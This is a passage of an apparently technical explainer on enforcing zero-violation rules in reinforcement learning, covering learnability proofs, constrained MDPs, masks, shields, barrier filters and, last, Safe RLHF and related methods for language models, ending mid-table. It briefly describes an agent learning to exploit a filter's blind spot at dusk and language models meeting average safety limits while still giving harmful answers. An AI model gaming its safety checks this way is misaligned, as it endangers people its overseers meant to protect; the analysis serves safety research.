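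Even a very low bound on the probability of a violation allows many violations when an agent is widely used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. If a fleet of couriers makes 10 million trips a year, a violation probability of one in a million per trip means ten violations a year on average.

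### Why "never" is unlearnable in general

A test concerns one fixed policy, but a learning algorithm has to choose a policy from its trials. Computer scientists often judge such algorithms by the standard of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible score. The number of trials it needs can depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

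In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin apply this standard to rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing endless runs with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A policy's score is the probability that its run satisfies the rule. They prove that an algorithm can learn a rule in the PAC sense, in every environment, only if the rule is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed number of steps after which every run has either satisfied the rule or broken it. "Hit nobody in the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "never hit anybody" is not, because a run without a hit so far can still break the rule later.

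The idea of the proof fits into two tiny environments that are mirror images of each other. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | Moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays in g | Moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays in g |
| Environment B | Moves to q with probability p, otherwise stays in g | Moves to h with probability p, otherwise stays in g |

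The rule is "never reach q", and an agent that reaches h is safe forever. In environment A, the best policy always takes action 1 and never breaks the rule, while an agent that always takes action 2 eventually reaches q with probability one. In environment B, the roles of the two actions are swapped.

Until the agent has left g at least once, its experience is the same in both environments. If the policy it settles on leaves g by action 1 with probability p, it stays safe in A with probability p. In B it reaches q with probability p, so it stays safe there with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities of staying safe add up to 1, so they can't both be close to 1, and no policy does better in the worse of the two environments than choosing by a coin toss.

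The chance of leaving g at least once in N trials is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. From this, Yang and coauthors derive the minimum number of trials for a failure probability of δ:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Transition probability p | Chance that a million trials show the transition | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 63% | 2.3 million |
| One in 10 million | 10% | 23 million |
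| One in 100 million | 1% | 230 million |

If the agent knew p, it could calculate how many trials it needs. But it doesn't, and any finite number of trials is too few if p is small enough. A better exploration strategy doesn't help, since the theorem also covers learners with a simulator that lets them try any action in any state as often as they like.

Such a small probability matters because the horizon is unlimited. Choosing the wrong action adds a risk of only p in a single step, which is well within any reasonable ε, but over an endless run the same mistake leads to q with certainty.

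Yang and coauthors also ran several existing algorithms for temporal logic on these environments. The goal was to eventually reach h, and p ranged from 0.1 to 0.001. As p fell, the algorithms needed far more samples to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy. These values of p are high compared with the probabilities of serious accidents, so the experiment illustrates the theorem in relatively easy cases.

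### Ways around the theorem

A designer can avoid the theorem by limiting the rule to a fixed number of steps. "Never hit anybody in the first million steps" is learnable, but only up to the error ε. If p is one in 100 million, the wrong action leads to q within a million steps with a probability of just under 1%, so an algorithm with ε = 0.01 doesn't have to identify the wrong action. If the risk must be exactly zero, the rule is again impossible to learn, even for a single step. In each of the mirror-image environments, only one action has no risk, and an agent that has never left g can't tell which.

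Discounting can also make a safety objective learnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that a score is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, which in this setting means that for every ε there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Suppose that a violation ends the run and carries a penalty of 1, discounted at γ = 0.99. After 459 steps, the discounted penalty is below 0.01, so later events can't change the score by more than that.

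"Never" fails this condition. Two runs can be identical for a billion steps before one commits a violation and the other doesn't. The rule scores them 0 and 1, however long they matched. The condition is sufficient for learnability but not necessary, so this failure alone doesn't prove that "never" is unlearnable. That proof comes from the mirror-image environments. The 2023 paper uses the condition to show that three existing objectives are learnable, including one whose learnability the same researchers had only conjectured two years earlier.

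The drawback, as with discounted penalties, is that late violations hardly count. A learner with ε = 0.01 may return a policy that is certain to hurt somebody at step 500, because that policy still counts as nearly perfect. Requiring a discounted cost of exactly zero would exclude this policy, but PAC learning never guarantees exactly zero.

Prior knowledge about the environment can preserve the original rule. The mirror-image argument fails if the designer knows a minimum probability for every possible transition, as in the damage-budget method of Castellano and coauthors. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses such a minimum to identify the possible transitions. Its algorithm finds a way to reach each state and tries every action there a set number of times. If a transition hasn't appeared by then, the algorithm rules it out with a stated confidence. *Reinforcement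 Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses a similar method and adds that the actions in any newly discovered state need the same number of trials.

If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, about 4,600 trials of an action without seeing a particular transition rule it out with 99% confidence. If the minimum is one in 100 million, it takes about 460 million trials. Assuming a minimum works well for a board game or a simple machine, because the designer can list the random events. For a courier working among people, assuming that nothing relevant is rarer than once in 1,000 trips is close to assuming there is no danger.

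Knowing a safe action is often more realistic. If the courier can always stay at the depot, it can obey the rule from the first day without learning anything. It then only has to learn how much more it can do without adding any risk.

An algorithm can also give a weaker guarantee. Yang and coauthors describe a best-effort method that runs for a set time and reports the smallest ε it can guarantee. In the worst case that ε is 1, which guarantees nothing.

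### Staying within a limit while learning

Many theorems about safe learning nevertheless guarantee "zero violation" with high probability from the first episode. They are compatible with the impossibility result because the learner starts from a known safe policy and the safety limit applies to an average.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the agent a policy whose expected cost is c₀, which is strictly below the limit τ. Their algorithm has two phases:

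1. Run the known policy and collect data, until even a pessimistic estimate of its cost is below the midpoint between c₀ and τ.
2. In each later episode, consider only policies whose pessimistically estimated cost is at most τ, and run the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

The estimates are pessimistic about cost, so that errors don't breach the limit, and optimistic about reward, so that the agent tries actions it knows little about. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost of at most τ. The total reward lost during learning grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode goes to zero.

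The length of the first phase is inversely proportional to the square of the margin τ − c₀. If the courier's known policy has no risk, tightening the limit from 0.001 to 0.0001 multiplies the bound on this phase by 100. At τ = 0, no policy qualifies as strictly safe, so the theorem doesn't apply. "Zero violation" again means only that the average cost stays within the limit.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, which learns a multiplier, requires the agent to know only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is. The agent may exceed the limit in early episodes, but the total excess stays below a constant however long learning continues. Episodes below the limit offset those above it in this total, so 5,000 episodes that are each 0.001 below the limit cancel out ten that each exceed it by 0.5.

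In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) add up only the amounts by which episodes exceed the limit. They don't let safer episodes offset these excesses, because avoiding one collision doesn't repair an earlier crash. When the limit must hold in every episode, they too assume a known, strictly safe policy, and they cite a proof that the requirement is otherwise incompatible with efficient learning, even in very simple problems. They consider the assumption mild because designers often have a "do-nothing" policy.

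Their algorithm for this case lets a learner explore under a limit on averages. In each episode, it randomly chooses between the known policy and a more ambitious one, with the odds set so that expected violations stay within the limit even under pessimistic assumptions. Suppose the courier's limit is 0.001, its known policy has no risk, and an untested policy might cause a violation every time. The courier may run the untested policy on one trip in 1,000. If the limit were zero, the courier could never run that policy, so it would never find out whether the policy was safe.

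Learning more slowly as the margin shrinks isn't just a weakness of these algorithms. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves that any algorithm that respects the limit in every episode must, in some environments, lose reward in proportion to

√T/ρ and 1/(dρ)

where T is the number of episodes, d is the margin of the known policy and ρ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. Over a million episodes with ρ = 0.001, the first term is itself a million. The agent then loses a roughly constant amount of reward in every episode, which means that it hardly improves.

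*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee of safety in every episode to environments with too many states to list, if transitions and rewards are linear in a known set of features. In each episode, the algorithm searches for the smallest weight on safety at which its pessimistic estimate still meets the limit. If even the largest weight fails, it uses the known safe policy. The number of episodes in which this happens grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

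This guarantee also concerns the expected total in an episode, whereas a prohibition is a limit on every single step. Kitamura and colleagues regard a limit on every step as potentially too conservative, which is sensible for their example of a drone that may briefly use a lot of energy as long as its battery doesn't run out. Their algorithm also uses softmax policies, which never rule out a forbidden action completely.

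### Counting the violations themselves

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, come closer to zero tolerance. They define a state as unsafe if its cost exceeds a threshold, and they add up the excess over all the states the agent visits, without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones. They assume that some policy avoids all unsafe states, but that the agent doesn't know one. They acknowledge that an agent that starts with no knowledge can't achieve zero violations.

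The algorithm starts by treating every state and action as safe. It records the transitions it observes and uses these to estimate the feasible set by elimination. In each episode, the agent takes the most promising actions among those that still seem safe. Each violation thus comes either from misjudging a state's cost or from a transition the agent has never seen.

The total excess grows no faster than about √(ST), where T is the total number of steps and S is the number of states. Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm with a comparably good reward can do better in every environment. But if every unsafe state is clearly above the threshold, the total stays below a constant. This case is the relevant one for prohibitions, because a state either violates a prohibition or doesn't.

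The constant can still be large because it includes a term S²AH², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. With 20 states, five actions and five steps, that term is 50,000. More importantly, the theorem limits how many surprises the agent can have, but not when they come. A transition with a probability of one in 100 million typically first appears after tens of millions of trials, and until then the agent can't tell whether another surprise is coming.

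### Learning without a margin

Some guarantees hold at a limit of zero, where strict feasibility fails. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, assume only that some policy meets the limit exactly. When the costs come from a fixed but unknown distribution, both the lost reward and the total excess over the limit grow no faster than about √T.

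When the limit is zero, an episode's excess is its expected cost, so with a cost of 1 per violation, this total is the expected number of violations during learning. Ignoring constants, a million episodes may contain about 1,000 violations, and 100 million episodes about 10,000. The number of violations keeps rising even though the rate per episode falls tenfold.

*A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* shows that for any algorithm that learns from N recorded steps instead of new trials, there is an environment without strict feasibility in which the expected excess shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Halving the excess therefore takes four times as many records. The paper's safety signal can be positive or negative, so the result doesn't directly cover a prohibition, whose costs are never negative.

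For a prohibition, the same argument in reverse gives a smaller floor. If an action causes a violation with probability 1/N, there is a 37% chance that N records of it contain no violations and so look the same as records of a safe action. A risk of about 1/N can therefore remain in the finished policy. Collecting a thousand times as many records reduces this risk a thousandfold, but reducing it to zero requires knowledge from outside the records.

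## Blocking forbidden actions outside the learned objective

If the designer already knows which actions are dangerous, they can block those actions and let an ordinary algorithm maximize reward over the rest. This requires no penalty or multiplier, and the agent doesn't have to cause harm to learn what to avoid. However, it requires a component that recognizes forbidden actions in every state the agent can reach.

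### Masking the courier's risky route

When there are finitely many actions, the simplest way to block forbidden ones is an action mask, which lists the permitted actions in each state. In a softmax policy, the program sets the score of each forbidden action to minus infinity, so its probability is exactly zero and the probabilities of the permitted actions sum to one.

Suppose the courier can choose the fast route for 10 points with a risk of p, the safe route for 8 or the slow route for 5. An untrained policy gives each route a probability of 1/3. Masking the fast route changes the probabilities to 0, 1/2 and 1/2, so the courier never takes it, even while exploring. Training then raises the probability of the safe route towards 1 and the average score towards 8 points per trip.

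The designer only has to know that p is above zero to write this mask. The same mask works for p = 0.1 and p = 0.000000001, whereas a penalty has to exceed 2/p. The mask lowers the courier's score by 2 points per trip, a loss that comes from the rule itself. If the yard is always empty, the courier gives up those points for no benefit.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that masking produces a valid policy gradient, so the usual training methods apply. In its experiments, masking kept working as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents that instead received a negative reward for invalid actions sometimes struggled to find even their first real reward. Agents trained with masking still behaved usefully when the mask was removed, but this does not show that they behaved safely.

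### Danger that lies several steps ahead

A mask that checks only the next step can let an agent reach a state where it can no longer avoid breaking a rule. In the earlier braking example, coasting for a second from 50 m breaks no rule during that second, but it leaves the car too close to the wall to stop. The mask therefore also has to remove actions that lead out of the feasible set.

*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) builds such a mask for a simulated aircraft with hard limits on heating, air pressure, load and speed. The method divides the flight conditions into about 10,000 cells and allows 20 combinations of throttle and angle of attack. Before training, it finds the feasible cells by the elimination described earlier, then removes every action that would break a hard limit or lead out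 of those cells.

Between 1 and 20 actions remain in each feasible cell, with fewer near the limits. Q-learning then uses only these actions, both when acting and when updating its values.

In the flight that Rastgoftar reports, the aircraft started at too steep an angle and returned to normal cruise without breaking a hard limit. This flight demonstrates the method but is little evidence of how often it fails. The pruning tests only one representative point in each cell. If a cell covered distances from 36 to 44 m and its representative point were at 40 m, the cell would count as safe even though a car at 37 m would hit the wall. Testing the worst point in each cell would prevent this error but leave fewer permitted actions.

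### Shields computed from a model

A shield applies the same idea to rules about whole sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to compute a shield automatically from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment. The shield allows permitted actions and replaces the others, whatever algorithm trains the agent. The paper argues that some model is necessary if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment, because without one nobody can know which actions to permit.

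When the rule is zero violations, this kind of shield keeps every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) states both properties precisely. But the shield also blocks any action that could lead to a violation with even a tiny probability, which may be most actions.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can have both properties if a small probability of violation is allowed. Suppose a coin toss sends the courier to the north yard or the south yard, and each yard has a careful route with no risk and a reckless route that is certain to hit someone. If the designer tolerates a risk of 0.5, a courier that is reckless in only one yard meets the limit, whichever yard it is. A shield that never interferes with such couriers must permit the reckless route in both yards. It then also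 permits a courier that is reckless in both, with a risk of 1. With a tolerance of zero, the conflict disappears because the reckless route is forbidden in both yards.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, handle a positive tolerance by adding the remaining risk allowance to the state. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and how to divide its allowance among the possible next states. If its allowance is 0.01 and two next states are equally likely, it may assign 0.02 to one and 0 to the other. The average allowance assigned must not exceed the current allowance, and no state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from there. They prove that every policy obeying these conditions stays within the overall limit during and after training.

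The experiments tested the shield with PPO on small simulated tasks, with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest task was a version of *Pac-Man* whose model had over 100,000 states even without the coins, which don't affect safety. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training on every task. CPO and PPO with a learned multiplier also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward on all the tasks. The shielded agent usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, but it was much slower on two bridge-crossing tasks, where it had to find a way around lava on the direct path.

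None of these experiments used a limit of zero. The method normally uses a slight overestimate of the lowest achievable risk, and with a limit of zero, any overestimate at the starting state makes the problem look infeasible. The designer can avoid this by using elimination to find the feasible set exactly.

### Filters for continuous actions

A steering angle or a braking force has infinitely many possible values, so a program can't list the permitted ones. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead, a number h that is at least zero in a safe region and negative outside it. The agent may let h fall, but only slowly as it nears zero:

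rate of change of h ≥ −α · h

Here α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. (The general definition also allows other increasing functions of h.) If the agent starts in the safe region and always satisfies this condition, h never becomes negative.

For the car, let h be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, or d − v²/10. Braking at b m/s² changes h at a rate of vb/5 − v, so the condition becomes

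b ≥ 5 · (1 − αh/v)

At 20 m/s with α = 0.5, the filter requires:

| Distance to the wall | h | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | 0 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

If the learned policy proposes to coast at 60 m, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s² instead, but it doesn't change a proposal to brake at 3 m/s².

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the hard part is finding a valid h for an agent with limited strength. Suppose the designer assumes the car can brake at 10 m/s² and uses h = d − v²/20. At 20 m, the filter requires braking at 10 m/s², but the real car can brake at only 5 m/s², so no available action satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for whether such conflicts can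 arise in a given region, for systems with linear equations of motion.

A filter also has to compute its answer in time. General-purpose solvers may stop without finding a solution, which doesn't show whether one exists. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) derive an exact test for whether a solution exists when there is one safety condition and a separate limit on each control input. With n inputs, their algorithm finds the best permitted action after handling at most 2n breakpoints, the points where the formula for the solution changes.

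Even a valid filter can leave the agent stuck. If an obstacle stands between a robot and its goal, the smallest safe correction may be to stop, and the robot may then stay there indefinitely. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists such deadlocks among the open problems, along with infeasible conditions and the difficulty of scaling to systems with many variables.

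### How projection affects learning

Barrier filters usually replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. This is a projection. If u is the proposed action, the filter solves

minimize ½‖ũ − u‖² over all safe actions ũ

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) assumes that the set of safe actions is never empty and is convex, meaning that any mixture of two safe actions is also safe. Convexity ensures that only one safe action is closest to any proposed action. Convexity fails for a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but cannot go straight ahead. In such cases, designers often use a smaller convex set inside the true one, which excludes some safe actions.

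Projection hides information from the learner. If the courier's top safe speed is 2 m/s, proposals of 3 and 10 m/s both become 2 and earn the same reward. A policy that proposes 10 therefore gets no sign that 3 would be closer to the permitted range. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. They compare two ways of training with a projection:

- The designer treats the filter as part of the environment, and the agent learns from the results of its filtered actions.
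- The designer builds the filter into the policy and computes gradients through it. Where several proposals lead to the same action, part of the gradient is zero.

They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both cases. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy. Penalizing the distance between the proposed and the executed action helps with both designs, and with such improvements, putting the filter in the policy matched or outperformed the other design in a range of tasks. This penalty is much easier to set than the one for violations because it affects only how well the agent learns, and the filter blocks unsafe actions whatever the size of the penalty.

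### Why a perfect filter costs no safe reward

Many researchers have suspected that a filter limits how good the final policy can be. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), prove that an ideal filter doesn't. They call a filter perfect if it has two properties in every feasible state:

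- Whatever action the agent proposes, the filter outputs one that is certain to keep it in the feasible set.
- If the proposed action is already safe in this sense, the filter leaves it unchanged.

They then define a filtered MDP, in which the filter is part of the environment. When the agent proposes an action, it experiences the transition and reward of the filtered action. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that:

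1. The feasible set isn't empty.
2. Every training episode starts in it.
3. The environment and the rewards don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
4. A perfect filter exists and also stays the same.

The theorem has three parts. The agent never commits a violation during training, whatever algorithm it uses. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered MDP. If a policy's return is within ε of the best possible in the filtered MDP, running that policy through the filter gives a return within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

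The last claim holds because the filter leaves every safe action unchanged and never outputs an unsafe one. In each state, the maximum over all proposals in the filtered MDP therefore equals the maximum over safe actions in the original one. Both problems then have the same Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so their best values are equal.

Suppose the filter replaces the courier's fast route with the safe one. The courier then earns 8 points for requesting either the fast or the safe route, and 5 for requesting the slow one. The best filtered return is therefore 8, which is the most any safe policy can earn but 2 points less than an unrestricted agent would get. Oh and colleagues' claim that safety doesn't limit performance holds only in comparison with other safe policies.

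The filter also has to stay in place after training. The courier has no reason to ask for the safe route rather than the fast one, so it may learn to ask for the fast route every time. The filter would still prevent every violation, but if it were removed, the courier would enter the yard on every trip.

### The Safety Gymnasium results

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car in two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the car had to reach a target without touching pillars or walls, and in Circle, it had to follow a circle quickly without crossing the walls. Computing the feasible set on a grid is impractical beyond about six dimensions, and these tasks have 40 or more. They therefore trained a neural network to estimate how safe each state is, along with a fallback policy that tries to avoid danger. They used these to build two filters:

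- The value-based filter accepts an action if the network rates it as safe.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car comes to a stop without a violation. A stopped car is safe in these tasks because nothing else moves.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The value-based filter had some because of errors in its network, but fewer than CPO or ordinary soft actor-critic. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the returns of the two unfiltered methods. In Circle, the rollout-based filter led to faster learning and a higher return, probably because it kept the car from wasting time on crashes.

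This is strong evidence that filtering need not hurt learning, and that checking an action's consequences is more reliable than relying on a learned safety score. But the comparison leaves out the training needed to build the filter. According to the extended version of the paper (2025), the fallback policy trained for 2 million steps, while the comparison of violations covers 100,000 steps of Goal and 150,000 of Circle. One filter can serve many tasks in the same environment, so this extra training matters less if the designer reuses the filter.

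### What the filter has to get right

Assuming a perfect filter hides most of the difficulty. One difficulty is that the filter needs a correct model of the environment or a bound on the model's error. If the car's filter assumes braking of 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, it lets the car get as close as 40 m to the wall at 20 m/s before braking, and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s. A filter that assumes 4 m/s² prevents this but makes the car brake earlier than necessary on dry roads.

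In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute shields for a set of possible transition probabilities, which the designer can estimate from samples. They prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for every model in the set. No number of trials without a violation can show that an action will never violate a prohibition, so a zero-tolerance shield must keep blocking the action unless the designer can rule out a violation another way. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned network that estimates risk. Its guarantee depends on the network's accuracy, and the theory covers only deterministic environments.

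The filter also has to detect forbidden actions correctly. Suppose the courier may cross the yard only when nobody is there, but its camera misses people in dark clothing. The filter will then sometimes let the courier cross while someone is in the yard. Training can make this worse. If the camera fails more often at dusk and the courier can choose when to set out, it earns more reward by leaving at dusk, because the filter blocks the fast route less often.

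Finally, every state that the agent can reach needs at least one safe action. If roadworks add some risk to every route, masking the risky routes leaves the courier with no permitted action, unless the designer has included one such as staying at the depot. Even stopping is safe only in some environments, since a car can stop safely among fixed pillars but not on a railway crossing.

### Keeping the policy itself safe

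Because a filter can hide an unsafe policy, Anisimov and coauthors restrict the policy's parameters instead of its actions. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, consider an agent that is safe in one task and then has to learn another. Further training can make it forget the first task's dangers. Their method has three steps:

1. List every state in which some action could lead directly to a violation, and label the safe actions there.
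2. Find a range for each parameter of the neural network such that every network within these ranges prefers a safe action in all the listed states.
3. Train on the new task, and after each update move any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

The second step relies on the fact that if a state has k safe actions with a total probability above k/(k + 1), the most probable action must be safe. This is because at least one safe action has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, for example, a total above 75% is enough. The guarantee holds only if the agent always takes its most probable action.

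In a 4×4 grid world with holes in the ice, the researchers moved the holes, retrained the agent, and tested it on the old layout. They did ten training runs per method. Agents retrained without restrictions avoided the old holes in only 10% of episodes. A common method that penalizes changes to important parameters raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. All three methods fully solved the new layout. On larger grids, up to 8×8, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

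The guarantee covers only the old holes, and the agent still learns about the new ones by ordinary training. The method also requires a list of every dangerous state, which is easy to make for a small grid but impossible for a robot with a camera. Its one-step labels are sufficient in this grid because every state next to a hole also has a safe move, but they would not be enough for the coasting car.

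### Safe actions that still accomplish the task

A filter that keeps a robot from hitting anything can still make it fail at its task. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) studies robot arms that have to avoid obstacles absent from their training data. The arms' policies generate short sequences of movements by gradually removing noise, as diffusion policies do. Projection moves a planned sequence to the nearest one that avoids the obstacle, but the result may be jerky or miss the object. Redrawing sequences until one is safe keeps the movements natural, but takes too long when safe sequences are rare. A third method, gradient guidance, steers each noise-removal step away from obstacles.

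CS-Pi combines projection with redrawing. It projects an unsafe sequence, adds noise to the result, and uses the original policy to remove the noise. It adds more noise when the projection moved the sequence farther, which can lead the policy to a different route around the obstacle. It repeats this until a sequence is safe. If it reaches a maximum number of rounds without finding one, it executes a projected sequence.

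In simulation, an arm had to take a cube from a shelf and put it on a table, with 150 trials per method:

| Method | Completed without a collision | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 3.3% | 80.0% |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| Redrawing | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Projection | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 3.3% |

CS-Pi is the most useful of these methods because it avoids most collisions and still reaches the cube. None of the methods met a rule of zero collisions. Gradient guidance came closest, with one collision compared with about five for CS-Pi, but it did so largely by moving the arm away from the obstacles and often away from the cube too.

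On a real robot arm, CS-Pi safely completed 55% of 20 trials, compared with 40% for projection and 25% for guidance. With so few trials, the lead over projection could be due to chance. The robot located the obstacles with cameras only once, at the start of each attempt, so an error in their estimated position or size could make an unsafe movement look safe. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that the method checks only one short sequence at a time. The arm can therefore finish a safe movement in a position from which no safe movement is possible.

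## Training language-model agents never to do something

A shield for the courier can check a distance or a speed. No such measurement shows whether an answer helps someone plan a crime or whether an email discloses a secret, because the same content can be expressed in so many ways. Developers of language models therefore often train a second model on human judgments to recognize violations. An agent can then meet a zero-violation requirement according to the second model and still commit violations that model misses.

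The rest of the problem fits the earlier framework. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network that assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A language-model agent also writes commands for other software to carry out, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. If the whole conversation fits in the model's input, the state includes all of it, so a rule such as "never disclose X after being told that it is secret" needs no extra memory.

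### A limit on the average answer

The standard way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) splits this score in two, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the most harmful one. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harmlessness judgments train a cost model, whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

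Dai and colleagues begin with a true prohibition, which is to maximize expected reward while the cost is at most zero for every prompt and every answer the model might give. They consider this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they replace it with a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer can raise d to demand a lower average, and a learned multiplier enforces the limit.

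As the first section explained, an expected cost of zero rules out violations only if costs can't be negative. Here they can. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show the consequence with two prompts:

| | Cost | Cost with negative values set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to prompt 1 | −10 | 0 |
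| Answer to prompt 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The model meets the limit even though one of its two answers is harmful. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation. Raising d doesn't prevent it. With d = 5, the model can meet the limit by making its first answer even more cautious, lowering that answer's cost to −15, and leaving the second unchanged.

They also observed the effect in training, starting with a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit made the model no safer, because it already met that limit.

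*Safe RLHF* nevertheless greatly reduced harm. The model went through three rounds of training, and before the second and third, researchers searched for new prompts that made it give harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. But at that rate, a model that answers 28 of these prompts has an even chance of giving at least one harmful answer. Many of the prompts aim to provoke harm, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. In the third round, the model already met its safety limit, and training mostly maintained its harmlessness instead of improving it.

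Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) simplify the procedure in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm, SACPO, trains the model first to be helpful and then to be safe, or the other way round. Each step can use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They prove that, in theory, the two steps lead to the same best policy as optimizing both goals together.

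SACPO also limits only the average safety score, and its theory assumes strict feasibility, meaning that some model can be safer than the limit requires. Wachi and colleagues consider this assumption easy to meet, since a model could refuse every risky request. They are right, but only because safe answers can score better than the limit, which also lets them compensate for violations in the average. If every violation counted as 1, every other answer counted as 0 and the limit were 0, safe answers could not compensate for violations, and no model could be safer than the limit requires.

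*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF. One replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and the other constrains the whole distribution of costs.

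### A limit on every answer

The obvious remedy is to stop safe answers from earning credit. Rectified policy optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, sets every negative cost to zero before averaging, as in the last column of the table above. An average of zero then again means that no answer is harmful. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
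2. The algorithm separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones.
3. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus λ times the cost.
4. It raises λ in proportion to the batch's average cost, with negative costs counted as zero.

The weight λ never falls, because the costs that raise it are never negative, whereas the multiplier in Safe RLHF can fall once the average cost is below the limit. Peng and colleagues prove that if λ can grow without bound, this penalized problem is equivalent to the strict problem that *Safe RLHF* started from. In practice they cap λ to keep training under control, so the algorithm uses a finite penalty.

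Tests of the method used two small language models. The cost model rated the results, and so did GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on a partly different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
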